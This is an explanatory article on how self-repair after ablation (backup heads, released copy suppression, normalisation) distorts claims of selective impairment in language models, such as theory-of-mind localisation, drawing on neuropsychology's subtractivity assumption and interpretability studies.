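# How self-repair after ablation distorts claims of selective impairment in neural networks

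## What a selective-impairment claim says and assumes

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher replaces the output of one part with another value while the network runs, then checks what the network no longer does well. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned about the brain this way by studying patients with strokes and other injuries. People who study language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) have adopted the method and much of the reasoning.

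In a typical study, a researcher disables a small set of units in a language model. The model then gets more questions wrong about what the characters in a story believe, but answers questions about grammar and facts about as well as before. The researcher concludes that those units serve belief tracking. This is a claim of selective impairment, meaning that an ablation reduces performance on one kind of task but spares matched control tasks. Its weakness is that it draws a conclusion about the intact network from evidence about a damaged one. If the remaining parts behave differently once the units are gone, that change can hide a real selective deficit or produce a false one.

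Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) report roughly this kind of result in *On Emergent Social World Models*. In each of 20 open language models, they identified the units (at most 1% of the total) whose activity differed most between stories that require reasoning about mental states and stories that don't, and set those units to zero. Accuracy fell on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others. It also fell on tests of pragmatics, which concerns what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. They had predicted the drop in pragmatics because their thesis is that the two abilities share machinery. They found no credible drop on two general language benchmarks, BLiMP (which of two sentences is grammatical) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

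"No credible drop" is a weaker claim than "no drop". On the scale of Tsvilodub and colleagues' statistical model, the loss on theory-of-mind tasks was 0.25, with a 95% credible interval from 0.14 to 0.35. The loss on the language benchmarks was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes both no loss and a loss as large as the one on theory of mind. In further tests, the same ablations hurt entity tracking (keeping track of where objects are through a series of moves) about as much as they hurt theory of mind. Stories about misplaced objects require entity tracking, so the ablated units may support that ability, which grammar tests would not have revealed. Some studies have no control at all. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticizes earlier work that located a "core linguistic region" by zeroing parameters without checking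 that the harm was confined to language.

### What an ablation changes inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Between the input and the logits the model keeps a running vector at every position, the residual stream. Two kinds of component change it. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, each of which carries information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") transform the vector at a single position. Both work by addition. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer $l$ is

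$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l,$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the attention layer and $m^l$ that of the MLP layer. So the final vector is the starting one plus everything that any layer has added:

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l).$$

The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. With the rescaling factor held constant, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so its contribution can be divided among individual heads.

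Each later term in that sum depends on the earlier ones, because every component takes the residual stream as its input. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its output on another prompt during one forward pass (a single run from input to logits). The weights stay the same, but later components receive a different residual stream, so their outputs can change too.

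To see what this does to an answer, take a test item from Tsvilodub and colleagues. Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run; while he is out, Mia moves them to a drawer. Where will Tom look first? The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its competitor:

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{bowl}) - \text{logit}(\text{drawer}).$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the margin, which is a reason to prefer the margin to a single logit. The margin also gives the odds directly, because the probability of "bowl" divided by that of "drawer" equals $e^M$. A margin of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. When each answer is one token long, accuracy, which most studies report, depends only on the sign of the margin. If the margin fell from 4.0 to 0.5, the odds would drop from about 55 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, but the item would still count as correct.

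### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to ask what component $A$ contributes to the margin, and they can give very different numbers. Write $\tilde a$ for the value that replaces its normal output on prompt $x$. The total effect is the change in the margin when later components are free to respond:

$$TE = M(x \mid do(A = \tilde a)) - M(x).$$

The direct effect is the change when all the other components, $R$, keep the values $r(x)$ that they had in the intact run:

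$$DE = M(x \mid do(A = \tilde a,\, R = r(x))) - M(x).$$

The $do$ notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the component's value directly, overriding what its inputs would have produced. McGrath and colleagues apply both definitions to the logit of the model's most likely token, and the same definitions apply to the margin. A negative number means that the ablation hurt.

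Suppose that only three components, $A$, $B$ and $C$, in that order, affect the answer about Tom's keys. The experimenter sets $A$ to zero. The figures are invented, and the rescaling factor stays fixed.

| Condition | A | B | C | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | |
| A removed, B and C held at their intact values | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
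| A removed, in a network where B depends on A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| A removed, in a network where B and C offset the loss | 0 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The direct effect is −3.0 whichever network this is. The total effect is −4.3 if $B$ needed what $A$ supplied, and the model now says "drawer". It is −0.8 if $B$ contributes more once $A$ has gone and $C$ subtracts less, and then a researcher who looks only at accuracy sees nothing happen. Under the fixed scale the two quantities differ by exactly what the later components did:

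$$TE = DE + \sum_{j\ \text{after}\ A} \Delta c_j,$$

where $\Delta c_j$ is the change in component $j$'s own contribution. In the last row that is −3.0 + 1.8 + 0.4 = −0.8.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, because later layers partly compensated for the loss. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a component takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later components.

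A component with a small direct effect can still be important. The model computes its answer only from the residual stream at the last position. If a head encodes, in the middle of the story, that Tom was out when Mia moved the keys, its direct effect is zero by construction, and it can influence the answer only through attention heads that carry the information to the last position. In the same experiments, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects.

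### The false-belief task and the false photograph

The story about Tom's keys belongs to a family of stories that the psychologists Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 to study children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the original set-up, in which a child watches a protagonist put an object in one place and then sees it moved to another while the protagonist is away. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) retells the best-known version, in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and Anne puts it under the couch while Sally is away. The child has to say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. To get both right, the child must distinguish the sandwich's actual location from Sally's outdated belief about it. A variant uses mislabeled containers, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate".

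Language models began to pass these tests some years ago. Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of his items, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman had already tried making the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn and had no false belief, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over such results comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They give the analogy of a robot with the rule "if there is a red dot in view, move the arm to the forehead", which would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself. A selective-impairment claim is about how the model reaches its answers, which is why people use ablation when test scores alone can't settle the question.

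It also means the control task has to be good. Besides reasoning about belief, a false-belief story requires following the plot, remembering where the object was, and answering with the old location although the new one is more recent in the text. The standard control for these other demands is the false-photograph story, in which somebody photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the question is what the photograph shows. Tsvilodub and colleagues give a version with a printed bus schedule instead of a photograph. The agency has since moved Route 9 to an hour later, and the question is when the bus departs according to the printed schedule.

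The false-photograph story has nearly the same structure as the story about Tom's keys. In both, something changes, a record of the earlier state isn't updated, and the question is about that record. The record is Tom's belief in one story and a photograph in the other. An ablation that damages the handling of outdated information in general should therefore lower performance on both. If it lowers performance only on false-belief questions, the loss has something to do with minds, or at least with something that accompanies minds in such stories. The pattern of errors also helps identify what was lost. A model that can track the keys but not Tom's belief should answer "drawer" both to the question about Tom and to the question about where the keys really are. A model that can no longer follow the story should do badly on both questions.

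The photograph control doesn't match the belief task perfectly. A story about a bus schedule has fewer people in it and fewer verbs of thinking and wanting, and the belief question often asks for a prediction of what somebody will do, while the photograph question asks for a description. Tsvilodub and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a control set of plain descriptions of people. Another of their sets keeps the story identical and changes only the question. In one item, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The test question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. This controls for wording better than the photograph does, but it no longer controls for reasoning about an outdated record, which was the photograph's purpose.

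Researchers also use the belief and photograph stories to choose which units to ablate. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, ran ten stories of each kind through a model and ranked units by the difference in activity. They followed a principle from brain imaging, that subtracting what the two conditions share leaves what is specific to belief. This method finds units that respond differently to the two kinds of story, but only the ablation can test whether the model needs those units for one kind and not the other.

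### What neuropsychology assumes about damage

Researchers who study brain injury have long used the pattern of abilities a patient loses to infer that the mind has separate parts. A patient who does badly on task A and normally on task B shows a single dissociation. This proves little by itself, because A may be harder, and almost any kind of damage affects hard tasks first. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, since each task would have to be harder than the other. The equivalent in a language model would be one ablation that harms false-belief answers and spares false-photograph answers, and another that does the reverse.

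Neuropsychologists have given the double dissociation great weight, perhaps too much. Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that one can arise even when the mechanisms behind the two tasks overlap almost completely. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues object in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that people often identify double dissociations by eye, as "high" against "low" scores, without asking how likely the pattern was to arise by chance.

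Even a statistically solid dissociation supports a conclusion about the healthy system only under further assumptions. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, list the usual ones: the mind consists of separable functions, local damage can remove one function and leave others, and everybody has roughly the same set. The last assumption matters most here. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, called it transparency, meaning that the patient's cognitive system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject" apart from a local modification. Max Coltheart later called it subtractivity, and in his version damage may impair or delete boxes and arrows in the diagram of the system but cannot add new ones.

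The inference needs this assumption because, if the patient is a healthy system minus $X$, whatever the patient can no longer do needed $X$. But if the rest of the system has also rearranged itself, the test scores describe the new arrangement. Fischer-Baum and Campana recount that Caramazza anticipated this objection in 1984 and granted that if the remaining components reorganised themselves from scratch, pathological performance would become irrelevant to understanding normal cognition.

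Some of these assumptions are either unnecessary or automatically true in a language model. The experimenter compares a model with itself, so there is no need to assume that all individuals share one architecture. Coltheart's version of subtractivity, read literally, also holds, because an ablation creates no new components or connections, and every surviving component computes the same function of its input as before.

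The assumption that the modification is local can fail, because changed inputs can change outputs anywhere downstream. Some of these changes are not a problem. In the third row of the table, $B$ falls because $A$ used to feed it. The intact network did depend on $A$ in that way, so the larger total effect correctly reflects the dependence. In the fourth row, however, $B$ rises to 3.3, which it never does on this prompt in the intact network. The margin of 3.2 therefore measures a way of answering that the experiment created. A researcher who subtracts this margin from the intact network's and treats the difference as $A$'s contribution will get 0.8, although $A$ contributed 3.0 in the intact network.

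The replacement value can also break the assumption. Later components receive the zeros as input, possibly input they never received in training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that zeroing units can do harm unrelated to the units' importance, by pushing the model's activity outside its normal range. The ablation has then added a disturbance, even if it added no new component.

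Neuropsychologists have a reply to such worries that language model researchers can't easily use. Suppose that healthy readers have two routes for reading words, an efficient one in the left hemisphere and a poorer one in the right, and that patients who lose the left route rely on the right one. Fischer-Baum and Campana count this as consistent with subtractivity, because the second route was there all along. They also consider takeover, in which another region starts to compute what the damaged one used to. They argue that even takeover is little problem for researchers who want to know which functions the mind has and care less about where they are located. It is a problem for researchers who map functions to places, because they may see a patient with damage to region $X$ and an intact ability and draw the wrong conclusion about $X$. The claim that these particular units serve belief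 tracking also maps a function to a place, so it is open to the same error.

### Compensation without learning

*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* notes that patients can keep regaining lost abilities for years after a brain injury. Researchers disagree about how this happens. The common account is that spared regions take on new functions; another is that patients find a different way of doing the task. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) re-examine many of the classic studies behind the first account and doubt that spared tissue takes on new functions at all. If they are right, more of the recovery must come from what the spared tissue could already do or from a change of strategy.

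Patients with damage to the left-hemisphere area for recognising written words often show extra activity in the matching area on the right, but brain scans don't settle whether this is a relocated function, an old secondary route or interference. Fischer-Baum and Campana cite evidence both that such activity interferes and that it helps. In one study of patients with aphasia (loss of language after brain damage), disrupting the active right-hemisphere areas with magnetic stimulation improved their speech. Yet when a second stroke hits those areas, patients tend to lose whatever they had regained, so the areas must have been helping.

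A network can also recover by learning. If a developer deletes some units and keeps training the model, the remaining weights change, and components may acquire functions they never had. This is close to the reorganisation from scratch that Caramazza worried about.

Compensation within a forward pass involves neither growth nor learning. When the experimenter replaces an output at some layer, the later layers process the altered residual stream with unchanged weights, and the compensation is complete by the time the model produces its logits. Once the experimenter removes the ablation, the model behaves exactly as it did before. The network therefore already had the capacity to compensate, though the intact model may never produce the internal inputs that trigger it. The closest case from neurology is the old secondary route, although a patient may need months of practice to use it well.

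Subtractivity is easier to test in a neural network than in a brain. A neurologist rarely has a record of the same brain before the stroke and can't hold one region at its old level of activity while another is missing. McGrath and colleagues point out that in a neural network the experimenter knows the entire causal structure, can read every variable at once and can intervene as often as needed. According to Fischer-Baum and Campana, practitioners have usually treated subtractivity as a working assumption, justified by the success of the research built on it, and not as a hypothesis to test. In a language model, researchers can test it on each prompt by running the ablation twice, once with the later components free to change and once with them held at their intact values, and comparing the two margins.

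## How later components make up for a removed one

The difference between those two margins is the amount by which the rest of the network made up for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this amount self-repair. They measure it on the logit of the correct next token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

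Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect of ablating an attention head, and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in that head's own direct contribution. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it reduces that contribution to zero but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If no later component depended on the head, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero. For a head that normally helps, negative self-repair means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't study it further.

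The formula measures how much self-repair occurs but doesn't identify its source. Researchers have identified three sources since 2022. Another component may start doing the removed one's job, a component that was cancelling the removed one's output may stop doing so, or the rescaling just before the logits may enlarge the remaining components' outputs.

### Takeover

The earliest known case is in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it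 was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and carries over information from that token in proportion to the weight. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and checked whether the margin fell. It fell most for three heads, which put most of their weight on the indirect object and raised the logit of whichever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

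When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the right name to the output on this task began doing so. They called these heads backup name movers and considered them the most surprising of several redundancies they found. They also recognized that this complicates mapping a circuit by ablation, because removing some components changes which others appear to matter.

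A year later, McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger model when they ablated whole layers. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, with the answer left off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and recorded what every layer contributed to the logit of the model's top token before and after. In the examples they show, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads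 when it loses one.

They also wrote down a toy model that shows why the total effect alone is hard to interpret. Let an input $u$ set a component $x$, so that $x = u$ in the intact network, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $f$ is whatever a later component adds. An experimenter sets $x$ to zero. Which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged? One is erasure,

$$f(x,u) = -x,$$

and another is self-repair,

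$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $u = 3$, the self-repairing network outputs 3 + 0 = 3 when intact and 0 + 3 = 3 after the ablation. The erasing network outputs 3 − 3 = 0 when intact and 0 − 0 = 0 after the ablation. In both cases, the ablation has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of zero. But the self-repairing network has two ways to produce the answer, whereas in the erasing network $x$ made no difference to the output even before the ablation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what $f$ contributes in the intact run.

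McGrath and colleagues measured how much the real model restored by adding up the changes in all later layers and comparing the sum with the removed layer's direct effect on each prompt. The relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. That figure describes how regular the response was, not how much was restored. The response was strongest when a middle layer was removed, and the later layers then made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

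Only part of this compensation came from later components taking over the removed layer's role. When McGrath and colleagues removed earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for a considerably larger share of the response. By layer 22, the MLP layers' share was more predictive than the attention layers' share. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit and lowered it less after the removal. The 92% therefore mostly reflects weaker erasure by these MLP layers.

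The cause of a takeover is less clear than the fact that it happens. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names in the intact model, on text other than IOI sentences, so they are backups only relative to this task. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started copying the name. They propose that some signal in the stream triggers name copying, and that the name movers normally remove this signal after responding to it. Without the name movers, the signal still reaches the backup heads.

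A later experiment by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, complicates this account. They studied heads that do the name movers' job, which they call retrieval heads. When they removed the retrieval heads' output everywhere, selected backup heads contributed more. When they removed it only from the input of those backup heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. It should have risen if the backup heads responded directly to the missing output, so other components apparently have to change first.

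### Released suppression

Besides the name movers, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to the names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this might be a kind of hedging, since training penalises a model heavily for being confident and wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of these heads, the eighth head of the eleventh layer, does on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next because it has already occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war". They calculated from the head's weights that, for about 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten the head lowers most. For about 96% of the vocabulary, the token the head attends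 to most strongly is the one the model is predicting. When they deleted everything the head does except lower predicted tokens that have already appeared, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

Another component's prediction triggers copy suppression, so the suppression stops if an ablation removes that prediction. On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the two suppressing heads partly cancel that prediction. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin rose. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Backup heads accounted for another part. McDougall and colleagues describe their mechanism as qualitatively different, because these heads had no large negative contribution to lose.

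The MLP layers at the end of McGrath and colleagues' model do something similar. They lower the logit of the top token when an attention layer has raised it, and lower it less when that attention layer is gone. Rushing and Nanda call the release "anti-erasure" and illustrate it with two components. An early one, $P$, adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one, $N$, which depends on $P$, adds $-0.7x$:

$$x - 0.7x = 0.3x.$$

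Setting $P$ to zero removes its direct contribution of $x$ to the logit. If $N$ then has nothing to cancel, its $-0.7x$ disappears too, and the logit falls by $0.3x$. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in $P$'s direct effect, which is $-0.3x - (-x) = 0.7x$. With $x = 2$, $P$ contributed 2 logits, removing it lowers the logit by 0.6, and self-repair is 1.4.

"Repair" is a slightly misleading word here, because no component took over $P$'s job and the model did not regain an ability. The loss of $0.3x$ is exactly what $P$ and $N$ together contributed in the intact network, so the total effect is a fair measure of what the model got from having $P$, and the direct effect overstates it. When another component does take over, the total effect is the misleading measure, as when component $B$ rose to 3.3 in the question about Tom's keys. Two heads can have the same direct effect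 and the same self-repair score and still differ in which measure is misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation in general is the release of an opposition already active in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to single MLP neurons. In the small model Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and identified the neuron that contributed most to self-repair for each token. That neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though its layer as a whole usually raised that logit. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the single most active neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

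The neurons that contributed most to the repair varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after such an ablation, in directions that largely cancel. Deleting a fixed list of anti-erasure neurons would therefore leave much of the repair in place.

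### Normalisation

Some of the repair happens after the last component has finished. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream vector by a scale factor proportional to the vector's length. This step is part of LayerNorm; many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that has the same effect. If an ablation shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits.

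The derivation is short. Suppose the ablated head is so late that no other component can respond to it. Its removal changes the residual stream only by the head's own output. Before the ablation, the logit is the stream's projection onto the token's output direction, divided by $S$. Afterwards, the projection has changed by the head's share and the model divides by $S'$, so the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta DE_{\text{head}}\right).$$

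Subtracting the old logit gives the equation in Rushing and Nanda's paper:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 to the logit, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit drops by 0.31. With a fixed scale, it would drop by 0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore restores 0.19, or nearly 40% of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output changed.

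Rushing and Nanda suggest that the vector gets shorter because components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them support the same token. Removing one then shortens the sum, and a replacement output from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to point the same way and restore the length. They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from other prompts, and on even more of them when they used averages or zeros.

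Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across models and layers. They offer this number as evidence that the mechanism exists and is not negligible, but warn against treating it as precise. They took only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited the restored share to between 0 and 100% on every token, because otherwise a few tokens with tiny direct effects would produce absurd averages. With this limit, an average of 30% could also arise if normalisation restored more than the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

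Later studies measured a smaller effect from normalisation. Gupta and colleagues found that it restored at most 0.21 logits of the IOI margin in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, and slightly increased the loss once they had ablated more than about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the response they examined. However, they pushed a signal towards its opposite instead of deleting it, and doing so does not necessarily shorten the stream.

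Part of the difference may come from what each study measured. Rushing and Nanda tracked a single logit, and the two later studies tracked a margin. Both logits in a margin pass through the same rescaling, so the equation holds for the margin as well:

$$M' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(M + \Delta DE_M\right),$$

where $\Delta DE_M$ is the direct effect on the margin. A margin is usually smaller than the logits it comes from, so the same ratio adds less to it. In the question about Tom's keys, the intact margin was 4.0 and component $A$ supplied 3.0 of it. With a ratio of 1.02, removing $A$ would leave 1.02 where a fixed scale would leave 1.0.

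The ratio is also always positive, so normalisation alone can enlarge or shrink a margin but can't change its sign. This means it doesn't affect a study that only counts which of two answers has the higher logit. But takeover and released suppression can both turn a wrong answer back into a right one.

### How the shares change with model size

Gupta and colleagues measured all three sources in the same experiments. They call the direct contribution lost through an ablation the deficit, $D$, and the drop in the margin the harm, $H$. The rest is bookkeeping:

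$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$R$ is the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less after the ablation, $N$ is the effect of normalisation, and $B$ is the net change across all other heads and MLP layers. $B$ therefore includes MLP erasure and any retrieval heads that were not ablated, as well as backup heads. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten retrieval heads with the largest contributions led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, $B$ supplied 0.51, reduced copy suppression 0.32, and normalisation the remaining 0.14. Copy suppression could have supplied little more, because it subtracted only 0.41 logits in total in the intact model.

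To test whether model size affects self-repair, Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose models that differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. For an ablation that caused a deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended up slightly higher than before the ablation. The largest restored about 0.12, which left a deficit of about 0.38.

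Both active sources of repair were smaller in the 12B model than in the 410M model. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin. In the intact 12B model they subtract 0.2 logits, or 5% of the margin, so ablation can release little suppression. The remaining attention heads also compensated less. In an experiment with somewhat larger deficits, they offset about 80% of the deficit that remained after suppression was released at 410M, and about 9% at 12B.

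Adding up contributions misses any influence a head has on the answer through later components. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations while holding the outputs of selected heads at the answer position to their values in the intact model. The figures are in logits, rounded to two decimals, and a negative loss means the margin grew.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss with all heads free | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppression heads frozen |
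|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, an ordinary ablation would make the removed heads look useless or even harmful. With the responding heads frozen, the same ablation lowers performance in the 410M and 1B models by about as much as the removed heads contributed. The 1.4B model falls between these two results, partly because freezing also reduced the removed heads' contribution to 0.71.

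The 12B model still compensates. Freezing its backup heads raises the loss by about 0.30 logits, although the changes in the attention heads' contributions summed to only 0.07. The response may involve many heads whose changes partly cancel, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. Covering 90% of the positive response took one head at 1B and 34 at 12B. In the 2.8B row, the loss is about twice what the ablation removed, so freezing did more than switch off repair. Components after the frozen heads still run and can add to the loss.

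These results come from one task with templated sentences. The trend with size also appeared in OPT, another model family, but it may not hold for belief questions. The safer conclusion is that a repair percentage measured in one model is a poor guide to repair in a model of another size.

### How much repair varies

Repair is also erratic within a single model, which averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models, mostly on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection on which Pythia trained. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on average, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating the head still reduced performance somewhat. Their data ruled out any simple rule, such as the network making up for 70% of every late head. McGrath and colleagues' figure of about 70% is an average for middle layers on one kind of factual prompt.

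The share of a head's contribution that was lost after ablation varied by token, from none to nearly all. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model's logit for the correct token went up. For some heads, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This is expected for heads with almost no direct effect, but one head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect and still showed no relation, possibly because later components made up for its removal almost completely.

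Other heads seem to get no repair. Rushing and Nanda give two examples, previous-token heads and induction heads, based on what they call anecdotal evidence. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position. Induction heads use that information to continue a repeated sequence, so after "Mia Smith ... Mia" they make "Smith" more likely as the next token. Many other computations build on both kinds, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that these heads may be too fundamental for the model to have several alternatives to them.

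This observation may call for caution for a simpler reason, which is that the self-repair formula starts from a head's direct effect on the output, and heads that prepare information for other heads have little direct effect. If one of them fails and another supplies the same information, there is almost no direct loss against which to measure the repair. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results may not carry over to forms of repair that don't show up as direct effects. A head that encodes Tom's absence would belong to this poorly understood group of heads.

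### Why networks repair themselves at all

Models never lose an attention head in normal use, so it is odd that they can still answer questions when one is removed. McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against such damage looks like a waste of parameters.

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, since the hydra effect occurs in a model trained without it. McDougall and colleagues also report copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had proposed dropout as the cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and a network that loses random parts at every training step would benefit from spares. Dropout could still strengthen compensation in models trained with it, which the results from models without dropout do not rule out.

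McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training, which adjusts all the weights at once, may occasionally break a working component. If this happens often enough, it would act as a natural form of dropout, and a network with spare components would have an advantage during training even if it never needed them afterwards. They offered no direct evidence that such breakage occurs. The idea also fits takeover better than the other two sources of self-repair, because copy suppression already has a use in the intact model and normalisation restores part of what was lost through its arithmetic alone.

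Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis, which builds on 2017 work on residual networks. On this view, many layers play roughly the same role, each reducing the error in the current prediction. Several heads in different layers can reduce the same error, and the earliest one that receives the relevant signal does so, leaving nothing for the others to correct. If an experimenter removes that head, the error remains, and the next capable head reduces it instead. Compensation would then be a by-product of how the model normally works and would not require dedicated spare components.

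The backup name movers fit this account well, since they copy names on other text and respond when they receive the name movers' input. Rushing and Nanda also tested single heads by adding a head's output to the stream that feeds the same head and running the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the drop was proportional to how much of its output they had added. This is expected if the head's output also marks the job as done. But other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict. The heads that seem to get no repair are also evidence against it, as are circuits in which each step needs the result of a particular earlier one. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains such a sequence, and Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

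Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for suppression. In each Pythia model, they applied the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after a given layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value partway through and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. They hypothesise that smaller models overshoot and that suppression corrects the excess. In four models that they followed through training, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together. As they note, this is only a correlation. The measured size of the overshoot also depends on the method used to read out the intermediate layers. If the hypothesis is right, suppression exists to correct the model's own predictions, and its release after an ablation is incidental.

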